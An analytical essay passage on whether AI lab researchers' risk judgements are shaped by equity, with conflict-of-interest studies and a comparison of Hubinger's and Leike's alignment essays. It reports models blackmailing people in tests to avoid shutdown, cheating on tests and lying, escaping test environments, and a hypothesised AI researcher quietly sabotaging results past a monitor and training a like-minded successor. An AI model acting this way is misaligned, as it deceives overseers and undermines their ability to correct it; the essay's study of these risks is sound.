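Access to new models also can't explain why the two companies differ. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models near the frontier, so if seeing such models were enough to alarm people, Coxon should have found roughly the same alarm at both. The prevailing mood in at least one company must depend partly on who works there or how they influence one another. Access could matter more within a single company, since senior staff see more than junior staff. This remains the most favourable reading of Marks's claim.

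Insiders' forecasts can also be checked. Stephanie Chan, another signer of the July letter, wrote that after a decade in AI she is still surprised every few months by how quickly it advances, however often she revises her predictions. Since her surprises all go in one direction, she should have revised further towards fast progress. The academic researchers in Grace's surveys seem to have underestimated progress too, since between 2016 and 2024 they brought their date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 19 years. This gives some support to lab staff who expect fast progress, and it suggests that outsiders should give their views extra weight on how soon very capable AI will arrive. It does not justify the same extra weight on whether such AI would be deadly, because no comparable record exists for that question.

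## Pay and shares

Lab employees may deserve extra trust about how fast AI is improving, but many also own shares that gain value if it keeps improving. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to publish details of its staff's shares as it prepared to list on the stock market. Most of what outsiders know about money at the labs comes from that filing, so the figures below are mainly about Anthropic.

### Salaries, options and vesting

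A researcher at a frontier lab usually gets a salary and a grant of shares. Anthropic's base pay for staff-grade software engineers runs from $350,000 to $850,000 a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. In 2025, competition between labs pushed total packages for a few elite researchers into the hundreds of millions, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*.

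The shares come as options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier let holders buy shares at an average price of 52 cents, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), so each option was worth about $82.50 when the company sold shares to the public at $83. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later for free.

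Employees own shares of either kind only once they vest, which at technology companies typically happens in instalments over about four years. Someone who leaves halfway through keeps the vested half and loses the rest. At Anthropic, nothing vests in the first six months, according to Mint's summary of an interview Coxon gave to Axios.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Staff have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price. In April 2026 Anthropic shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares this way at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later, public investors paid more than three times that price per share.

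### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) describes Dario and Daniela Amodei ringing the opening bell while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI. The shares closed 17% up (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

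Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, puts the staff's holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reaches this total by multiplying 2.8 billion shares (1.77 billion under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units) by $83. The total is before tax and includes unvested shares. It also leaves out the cost of exercising the options, but that is only about $5 billion, at an average of $2.91 a share.

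The average is misleading in any case, because early employees hold so much of the total. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The typical employee would then hold a little over $10 million, a quarter of the average. But the filing doesn't show what individuals own, and Khaleej Times says Reuters could not verify the estimates. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says an earlier article in The Observer, also citing Hill, put only about 50 people above $100 million. On either estimate, the typical employee holds at least $1 million in the company, much of it on paper.

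Researchers can't freely sell their shares when a lab goes public. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a fixed period after the listing when they can't sell. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its 2026 results. From then on, most will need a trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and the first sale.

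An employee who sees an alarming test result therefore can't sell quickly, and a public warning that lowers the share price also reduces the employee's own wealth. The plans may help judgement in one way. A wealth adviser to Anthropic staff thinks executives will find it easier to discuss sensitive information with employees, because employees won't be able to trade on it. That could make important facts less likely to stay with one person.

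When employees joined affects their wealth more than their seniority does. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, says early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who arrived just before the listing. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff have joined since then. These newer employees have less wealth, but a larger share of it depends on their staying at the company.

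### Which opinions the shares reward

A researcher with a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $10 million would lose $1 million, or two years' salary, if the share price fell 10%. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on the morning after the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The researcher therefore has a strong interest in the company's growth, but it is less obvious which opinion about extinction would serve that interest.

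Shares in a frontier lab do best if AI becomes very capable soon, customers pay for it and nothing interrupts the work. Researchers who hold shares therefore have most reason to resist the capability sceptics' view. They have less reason to deny that superintelligence could kill everyone, because the share price doesn't depend on what one employee privately thinks, and anyone who would expect to die in such a disaster has stronger reasons than money to want to foresee it. They do have a financial reason to resist the conclusion that the lab should stop for a long time, because stopping would cost them money.

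A researcher can therefore report a 10% p(doom) without going against their financial interests, so long as they also believe the lab should keep training. Money is more likely to affect their opinions about delays, regulation and the lab's own safeguards. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is easy to make while the shares are rising, and it will mean more if Anthropic keeps it when a delay lowers the price.

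### Experiments on judgement under an interest

Nobody has run an experiment on lab researchers with and without shares. The closest evidence comes from law, accounting and medicine.

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They put participants in pairs, made one the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and gave both the same case file. Each had to predict what a judge would award, with a bonus for coming close. When participants knew their side before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000. The pairs then tried to negotiate a settlement, and 28% of the pairs who had known their sides from the start failed, compared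 with 6% of the others.

The participants had only a few dollars at stake, yet knowing their side evidently changed how they read the evidence. It may therefore matter when a lab researcher first studied the arguments about extinction. Someone who worked through them as a student resembles the participants who read the file before learning their side, while someone who first met them at the lab, a week into the job and after signing a share grant, resembles the participants who already knew theirs. But the experimenters assigned sides at random, whereas AI researchers choose their employers, often because of views they already hold. Evidence about AI also keeps arriving, so even a researcher who formed an opinion early will read this year's test results while owning shares in the lab.

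Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff later found that the bias shrank when they asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. Telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected it to affect the other side. A lab could easily ask a team to write the best case against a release before deciding on it, though the exercise might soon become routine.

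These participants may have believed their predictions, or they may have been arguing for their side. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tried to separate these explanations in experiments published in 2010. Participants valued a fictional company, some as auditors for the buyer and some as auditors for the seller. They then gave a private estimate and earned money for coming close to the opinion of impartial experts. In an early account in Harvard Business Review, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that the sellers' auditors still valued the company about 30% higher in private than the buyers' auditors did. If the auditors had only been trying to please their clients, they should have stopped exaggerating once an honest estimate paid more.

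This makes it harder to rely on a lab employee's report of feeling no influence from money, because the auditors presumably felt none either. A p(doom) is also at least as open to interpretation as the value of a company. But the participants were students who had just met their "client", and some may have stuck to their first valuation to be consistent. A researcher with years of experience and a reputation to protect might do better.

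Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from favouring the side that hires them. In 2013 they reported paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them scored the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert rated that offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. The difference was smaller on a scoring system that relied mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

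This experiment is the closest of these to the question about AI, because the experts were estimating a future danger from incomplete evidence. It suggests that professional training protects only weakly against bias and that fixed scoring rules protect better. A lab's test of whether a model can hack a given system has such rules, but a researcher's p(doom) does not. The main difference from the AI case is that an expert hired by the prosecution knows what the prosecution wants to hear, while it is much less clear which p(doom) a lab wants from its staff.

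Medicine provides evidence from real research rather than a laboratory task. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence, covering 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the treatment.

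So the bias probably came in through choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to compare with or which results to publish. Labs make similar choices when they decide which dangers to test for and when to stop looking. A company can publish a careful evaluation of a model and still have chosen an easy question. But drug companies may sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. The comparison is also limited because a drug trial shows whether patients got better, and no lab can run a trial of superintelligence.

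### Disclosing the interest

Researchers often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosure in 2005 with jars of coins. One participant saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to estimate its value, with advice from another who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16.50 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the people they advised didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

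The listeners discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the $4 by which it had got worse. Their estimates became less accurate, and the advisers made more money. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt that the warning entitled them to.

A lab employee who writes "I own shares in Anthropic" above an essay on why Anthropic should keep building could feel the same freedom to exaggerate, and readers may think that noticing the disclosure is enough to deal with the problem. But the coin advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to lose. A researcher who signs an essay has to face colleagues and critics who know the subject, and a false statement can damage their reputation for years. That should limit outright exaggeration, though not the sincere bias that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found. Still, the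 experiment is a good argument for removing the financial interest where possible.

### What lab employees have done about it

Coxon left Anthropic after four months and told Axios that none of his equity had vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This answers the charge that his warning was a marketing stunt, at least as far as his Anthropic shares are concerned. He also gave up a lot. If the company used a share price close to April's $25.91 to set the size of his grant, the grant would have more than tripled in value by the listing.

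His decision shows that his testimony should be discounted only slightly for financial interest, though he may have had other reasons to leave. We can't infer from it what his former colleagues would say if they had no shares.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years studying AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help decide how its model Claude should behave. He did so even though he gave AI like Anthropic's a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. One reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

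Carlsmith replied that he would accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough for them to vest, and might give them up later. He mentioned the good that donations could do, but said he also valued security, freedom in his career and being able to help his family. He planned to live so that he could afford both to leave and to absorb a fall in the shares' value.

He also distinguished between shares distorting a person's beliefs about what is safe and shares making the person act against those beliefs. His plan deals mainly with the second problem, because low expenses let an employee resign when he thinks he should but don't help him recognise when that is.

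Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said in the discussion that his equity had very little effect on his decisions. He said he would give it up for even a small gain in safety, and that he didn't notice the money influencing him when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt him. He thought he was biased in many ways, by his friends, his secure job and the pleasure of being an insider, and that his shares were a tiny part of that bias.

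His offer is probably sincere, but nobody at a lab gets to trade shares for a known gain in safety. Employees have to decide whether a strange test result matters, and a bias would affect that judgment. Someone who would gladly give up $10 million to prevent a disaster may still be a little too quick to conclude that the result doesn't point to one. Thomas could be right that friendships matter more, but that would be a reason to worry about both friendships and money.

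Many Anthropic employees plan to give their shares away, and the company encourages it. According to Mint, people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic will add three times as much. People hired later can pledge a quarter, and Anthropic will add an equal amount. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares.

Such pledges make an employee's interest in a high share price less selfish, but they can also make it stronger. An early employee who pledges $5 million of shares directs $20 million to charity once the company adds its contribution. If the share price falls by 10%, the charities lose $2 million. A generous person who thinks the money will save lives may find that harder to accept than losing $2 million of their own savings.

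Anthropic also tries to hire people who care less about money. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about employees putting money before the mission, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified the account. That answer seems honest, but the question favours candidates who can give a better-sounding one.

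Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff in cash, at the same level as everyone else. This would be the most direct remedy for people who judge whether a model is safe to release. They would still depend on the company for their salary, but each decision would affect their salary much less than it would have affected the value of their shares. If a lab instead expected safety staff to turn down equity without replacing it, they would take a large pay cut, and some good researchers would choose other work.

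### Campaigners, funders and sceptical founders

People outside the labs also earn money from their views on AI. Critics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that it has paid Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. If either announced that the danger from AI was small, donors might well stop giving.

A fair comparison would cover what each person would lose by changing their mind. Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, could probably earn more by returning to industry, so his salary is a weak reason for him to stay worried. Yudkowsky has fewer obvious alternatives, although he could presumably live well as a writer. A lab researcher who becomes more worried loses nothing by staying and saying little, but may lose millions by resigning. The sums are much larger at the labs, but a campaigner's income depends more directly on holding one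 particular opinion.

Yudkowsky says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also says he has redirected the institute twice. He started out in favour of building advanced AI as fast as possible, but decided in 2001 that it might need aligning. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time. This is good evidence that he will give up a plan. But in both cases he became more worried, so they don't show how he would respond to evidence that AI is less dangerous than he thought.

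Sceptics who run AI companies can have much more at stake. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and readers immediately brought up their motives. One founder conceded that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but said he had argued against the doomers for years before the company existed and could have made more money by keeping quiet. Having formed an opinion before acquiring a financial interest in it is a good defence, for the reason Babcock's experiment suggests. Yudkowsky and the many lab researchers who were worried before they had any shares can use the same defence. But it explains less well why none of them has changed their mind since.

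The funders' position is the most complicated. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have funded much of the research on AI risk, were early investors in Anthropic. Financial Express, citing The Observer, reports that they and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt stand to gain about $43 billion. Moskovitz was also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's previous employer, which therefore had a connection to Anthropic's success before Carlsmith joined the company.

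More such money is coming. Anthropic has set aside about 934 million shares to match its employees' donations. At the listing price, these shares would be worth about $78 billion. Some of the money will probably go to organisations that study or campaign about AI risk. Their staff would then have a reason to keep the public worried about AI, but also a reason to avoid calling Anthropic reckless. The claim that doomers are paid to frighten people leaves out the second reason.

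### Changing opinions or keeping people quiet

Money could affect what lab researchers believe, or only what they say and whether they stay at the lab. As with pressure from colleagues, an anonymous survey would reveal only the opinions that researchers still hold in private, not whether money had changed their beliefs.

A rough calculation suggests that money discourages resigning more than it discourages objecting. Suppose the researcher with $10 million in shares is considering objecting to a release. If the objection has a 5% chance of delaying the release, and a delay would lower the share price by 2%, the expected cost to the researcher is 0.05 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $10,000, about a week's salary. Resigning would cost far more. Khaleej Times reports that $73 billion of the $119 billion gain on Anthropic's options had vested by the end of September. If the researcher's shares are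 divided in the same way, leaving would mean losing about $4 million in unvested shares.

Founders' decisions matter most, and founders also have the most money depending on each one. Fore puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion. A founder who could order the same delay alone would lose about $400 million on paper, or $80 million after giving away 80%.

However, the experiments found sizeable bias even when the financial incentive was small. Babcock's participants had a few dollars at stake, and Murrie's experts were paid regardless of the score they gave. Being on a side seems to have been enough to bias them. If that is true of labs, a researcher with no shares would have much of the same bias, and paying researchers in cash instead of shares would help less than Carlsmith's readers hoped.

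Wealth can also make people more independent. A researcher with several million dollars in vested shares can afford to be fired, and the best ones can find another job in a week. Curi describes top researchers at OpenAI openly criticising a pro-AI political group, after which the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Vested shares therefore make it easier to speak, though unvested shares are still a reason to stay and keep on good terms with the company. OpenAI's old exit agreements took away much of that freedom, because people who wouldn't promise not to criticise the company risked losing even their vested shares.

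Money is probably a poor explanation of anyone's p(doom). Some of the most alarmed people in the industry work at Anthropic, whose shares have risen enormously. Money better explains why alarmed people stay, and it may well make them too ready to believe that their staying helps. We may learn more from the listing, because in early 2027 Anthropic's employees will be able to sell a large part of their shares, and the longest-serving will have little left to vest. If money has mainly been keeping people quiet, more of them should start to resign or object in public, including some who have never spoken up before. If they have instead come to believe what suits a shareholder, they may not change their minds after selling.

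## How lab researchers answer the arguments in writing

Outsiders can read what lab researchers write about arguments they disagree with, though they can't see how much money or friendship has shaped a researcher's opinion. The restatement and same-standard tests suit such texts best. Only a few lab researchers have published such texts, and most of them work on alignment, so we can learn little from their writing about how the engineers who train the models think.

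### DeepMind's ratings of Yudkowsky's list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will end in ruin. Two months later Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). In it, eight members of the company's alignment team rated each argument on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", often with comments. All eight had read the original list, but some rated short summaries made up mostly of Yudkowsky's own sentences.

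Nine arguments drew the most agreement, four drew the most disagreement and sixteen split the team. These are some of them.

| Yudkowsky's claim | The team's ratings | One rater's comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human ability or human speed of learning | Mostly agreement | Other machine-learning researchers may well disagree |
| A badly aligned superintelligence could easily take over | Mostly agreement | It could use human institutions to do so |
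| Some problems may first appear in systems that are already dangerous | Mostly agreement | Researchers can create similar problems in safe systems first |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Split | Western labs might agree among themselves, which could be enough |
| The AI's way of thinking will be utterly alien | Split | It will probably form many of the same concepts as people |
| Someone must carry out a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a deadly AI | Mostly disagreement | Stricter rules and better explanations of the risk are better uses of AI |
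| A world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now | Mostly disagreement | Many surviving worlds don't have one |

The team sided with the doomers on the step that risk sceptics such as Xing dispute. One rater thought an AI that could only send text, but that many people trusted for advice, could probably take over if its developers were careless. The raters disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about what people can do before then. He expects a small group to save the world with one drastic move. One rater thought it more likely that a small group would want to build a dangerously ambitious AI and that most of the world would want to stop it. The team was also divided on whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception. These researchers could accept much of the argument for doom and still think disaster was avoidable.

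The raters pass the restatement test fairly easily. They worked from Yudkowsky's own words, and several of them separated what he literally claimed from what he seemed to imply. For example, he argues that discovering that a medium-strength AI plans to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger one that doesn't. One rater agreed, but added that such a discovery would completely change the public debate about the risk. Krakovna acknowledges in her post that this habit made the ratings hard to interpret, because people often accepted an argument but rejected its implications for the danger, then settled on "mostly agree". It would have been better to rate the argument and its implications separately.

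The lab researchers do less well at holding both sides to the same standard. Yudkowsky says developers have no general way to give a system particular inner goals or to check that it has them. Two raters mostly disagreed, because interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could solve this. But another rater said interpretability was still far from explaining most of what goes on in a model. When Yudkowsky claimed that nobody knows how to make a system care about particular things in the world, one rater answered that there were no great examples of this failing either. So raters counted both a success that hadn't happened yet and the lack of a past failure against the doomers. Another rater wrote that anyone with a lower p(doom) basically has to reject the claim that too few people understand the risks, which lets people's existing view of the risk decide how they rate the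 claim.

Different people may have made these lapses. The post gives no names and sorts each argument's ratings from agree to disagree, so a reader can't follow one person from argument to argument, as the test requires. The anonymity probably made the raters franker, which may have been worth more than being able to trace their answers. The team also gave others its own views to criticise. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), a collection that Krakovna posted under her forum name, lists the team's accounts of how AI might cause a disaster.

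Krakovna probably did not want the doomers to look weak. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from technology, according to *Victoria Krakovna on AGI ruin*. In a later note on the ratings, she guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. She had hoped other groups would run it too, but as far as she knew, none had.

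One way to decide whether to listen to Yudkowsky is to look at his forecasting record. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, one person claims that the people around Yudkowsky who disagreed with him predicted the path of AI quite precisely. Another replies that this is true only of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who wrote a response to the list that several DeepMind raters cited. But even Christiano seems to have lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he reportedly now gives only a 40% chance that AI's final rise will be slow by his own definition. Christiano may still have the better record, but not by enough to justify dismissing the list because Yudkowsky wrote it.

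### Hubinger and Leike on how hard alignment is

Two senior Anthropic researchers have drawn different conclusions from largely the same evidence. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal company document. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who helped lead alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Hubinger thanks Leike for comments, so they presumably knew each other's arguments well.

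They agree that current models behave well. Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system puts a model in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI system then judges the model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too.

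Leike had not expected this. Earlier in 2025 companies were using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well". His colleagues made some training data to reduce the blackmail and similar behaviour, and such behaviour almost disappeared, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He concludes that simple corrections work very well.

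Hubinger accepts the improvement but thinks it is weak evidence about the hard part of the problem. Researchers could fix these faults because the models hid them badly, often writing out their bad intentions in plain English. He expects more capable models to hide such faults better. Leike mostly agrees, saying that alignment is still on "easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. They disagree about how reassuring success on the easy version should be.

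They disagree most about reinforcement learning on long tasks. Hubinger expects companies to train AI for tasks like running a business for months, because that would be worth a lot of money. Such training would reward gathering resources and influence, and to do well a model might have to become an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes its goals. Its results would then look good, and the training would no longer correct it. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally brings out a harmful character that the model can imitate, and 5–10% to harmful goals that arise while a model is only learning to predict text. He has since cut the last figure to 1–5%.

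At the midpoint of each range, the chance that at least one of these problems becomes catastrophic is between 22.5% (if the smaller problems only occur along with the largest) and 38% (if no two occur together). He didn't say how many people would die in such a catastrophe, so this is consistent with the more than 10% chance of human extinction he gave the following September.

Leike thinks the growth of reinforcement learning so far is solid evidence that developers can manage the problems it causes, though he adds that the growth is far from finished. Hubinger seems to have the better argument here, because good behaviour on tasks that take hours is weak evidence of how models will behave after training on tasks that take months. But someone who calls every success "the easy version" could never be reassured. Hubinger partly avoids this problem, since he lowered one of his estimates when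 the evidence went against it. He also wants to study long tasks now, using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares them to the fruit flies biologists use. If long training kept failing to produce models that fake good behaviour, Hubinger should lower his 20–25% estimate as well, though he doesn't say what result would be enough.

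The same test applies to Leike's audits, which would mean little if models behaved well only because they noticed they were being audited. He reports that Anthropic found some training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests. After researchers removed it, the model noticed tests less often and also behaved better. That is good evidence, though only for one company's model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both since disclosed that models escaped from test environments or got into real computer systems without permission. These 2026 incidents don't directly contradict Leike, who was writing about other kinds of misbehaviour, but they should somewhat reduce any optimism he gained from the good audits of 2025.

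Leike wants to build an AI system that his team can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, then leave it to work out how to align a superintelligence. The team could check the system's work because it would be in their own field. He thinks such a system is close. Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code and reads most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their staff than lose their AI tools.

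Hubinger calls this a very good plan but gives several reasons it might fail. Someone has to align the automated researcher first. People may still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and a race could leave too little time to finish. In the discussion below his essay, he says he worries most about an AI researcher that sabotages its own work. It could reverse the sign of a few experimental results, which would take so little reasoning that a monitor reading its notes might see nothing odd. It could then help train a successor that shares its goals, without having to take over anything itself.

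One of Leike's readers argues that models could cause problems even without bad intentions. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones, so agreement among them shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Leike suggests having the models repeat their most interesting results many times, but that wouldn't reveal an error they all share. Alignment research is also a task without clear right answers, and Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on such tasks, made little progress and doesn't really know why.

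Both essays pass the restatement test. A doomer could read Leike's description of the unsolved problem without objecting to much, and Hubinger gives the optimists' evidence its full weight. Hubinger also answered critics on both sides. One commenter, arguing much as Yudkowsky does, rejected Hubinger's remark that Claude 3 Opus might, on reflection, want about as good a future as an ordinary person would. The commenter thought Anthropic had come at most a millionth of the way to that point. Hubinger replied that it depended on what "on reflection" meant, and that his whole point was that people should not infer too much from good behaviour today.

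The optimists' best case came from a commenter, Adrià, who argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, an aligned model can help supervise the next. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and might work, but objected that the gaps between models are growing, because progress is exponential, and that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch problems. Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, pointed out that the index, which measures AI progress, rises in roughly a straight line. Hubinger conceded that measurement was tricky and cited AI companies' exponential revenue growth as further evidence. That was one of his weaker answers, since revenue also depends on prices and on how many customers have heard of the product.

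Adrià then listed the points that would change his mind if he was wrong about them, and asked readers not to hold it against Hubinger if he had no time to reply. Forum readers were less generous to Adrià, whose long first comment at one point had a score of 2 after 19 votes. A lab researcher who looks for criticism on the forum will probably hear more from doomers than from optimists.

Hubinger and Leike both work at Anthropic but disagree about how hard alignment is, so their employer clearly doesn't dictate a view on it. Leike was already hopeful in 2023, when he was still at OpenAI and told 80,000 Hours that his approach was "pretty likely going to work". But neither of them considers in his essay whether Anthropic should stop. All nine things that Hubinger says "we" should be doing are kinds of research. That is natural in a document for fellow researchers, but his estimates would also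 support a case for waiting.

### A shorter hearing for capability sceptics

Full reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by people working at frontier labs are hard to find. The most detailed reply from inside the industry is by Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who chose the book because they found no other text as close to a standard case for doom. Mechanize doesn't train frontier models, though. The shortage of reviews from frontier labs matters less because the DeepMind ratings and Hubinger's essay cover many of the same arguments.

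Capability sceptics have more reason to complain. No lab team appears to have gone through the arguments of LeCun, or of Narayanan and Kapoor, the way DeepMind's team went through Yudkowsky's. Hubinger and Leike both assume that much more capable AI is coming and ask only whether people will be able to align it.

Lab researchers could easily write a serious reply to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also limits the danger, because hospitals, banks and governments won't give an AI system control of anything important until it has proved reliable in small matters. Leike's account of his own team contains a good answer. Anthropic began to rely on Claude for most of its research code within a year, and nothing outside the company slowed that down. If Hubinger is right that a misaligned model would do its damage inside the lab, by sabotaging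 research on its successor, slow adoption in hospitals won't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster coding doesn't make research much faster, because experiments still take time and computing power. Each side has a reasonable point, and it would be useful for a lab researcher to debate this with them.

Some people at the labs have treated the question as open. In 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a long paper on AGI safety that lists its assumptions, among them that present methods will keep working and that AI won't stop at human level, and gives reasons for each. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress, such as slow experiments, missing data and people who resist change. He concludes that AI could still fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He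 weighs these limits seriously, but uses them to estimate how soon the benefits will arrive and spends little time on whether his overall view is wrong.

The best exchange of this kind took place outside the labs. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. They set out what they agreed on, including that AI would stop being a normal technology if far more capable AI arrived in the next few years. Lab researchers could presumably have a similar conversation.

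Alignment researchers do have an excuse for ignoring the capability sceptics, because alignment can wait if the sceptics are right, so it makes sense to prepare for the case in which they are wrong. Many sceptics have also underestimated how quickly AI would pass particular tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how AI will be adopted over decades, and a few years of fast progress can't settle it. Ignoring them matters little when a lab researcher is choosing experiments, but it matters more when the researcher is deciding whether the rest of the world is moving towards superintelligence so fast that a careful company must build it.

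Some researchers at the labs are sceptics themselves, mostly about how dangerous AI is. Alex Turner, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, said in a talk at his old university that it isn't hard "as a question of computer science" to make an AI system put the intended goals first. He knows the opposing case well, because he was the lead author of a 2021 paper that doomers often cited as mathematical support for the idea that AI will seek power. He has since argued publicly that the result has little bearing on the systems that training actually produces, which is unusual for someone known for the original argument. One reader was shocked by the talk and called his attitude naive, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent two decades on the problem without solving it. But the institute's failure is weak evidence unless it was working on the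 right version of the problem. Turner still worries about AI and wishes the boom had never happened.

In another sceptical argument, published in 2022, Ben Edelman and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, argued that the world is too chaotic for anyone, however clever, to plan very far ahead. An AI system with long-term goals would therefore have only a limited advantage over people using AI tools for short tasks. This bears on Hubinger's greatest fear, because companies will have less reason to train AI on year-long tasks if long-term planning has little benefit. Barak and Edelman may still be right. Recent AI systems can work alone for much longer than those of 2022, but mostly on programming and similar problems, where the results don't depend on what millions of other people do.

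### The race argument

None of this explains why a worried researcher would help to build the thing. The race argument offers a reason, but it depends on several premises:

- Someone will build superintelligence soon whether or not this lab takes part.
- This lab is less likely to cause a disaster than the one that would otherwise lead.
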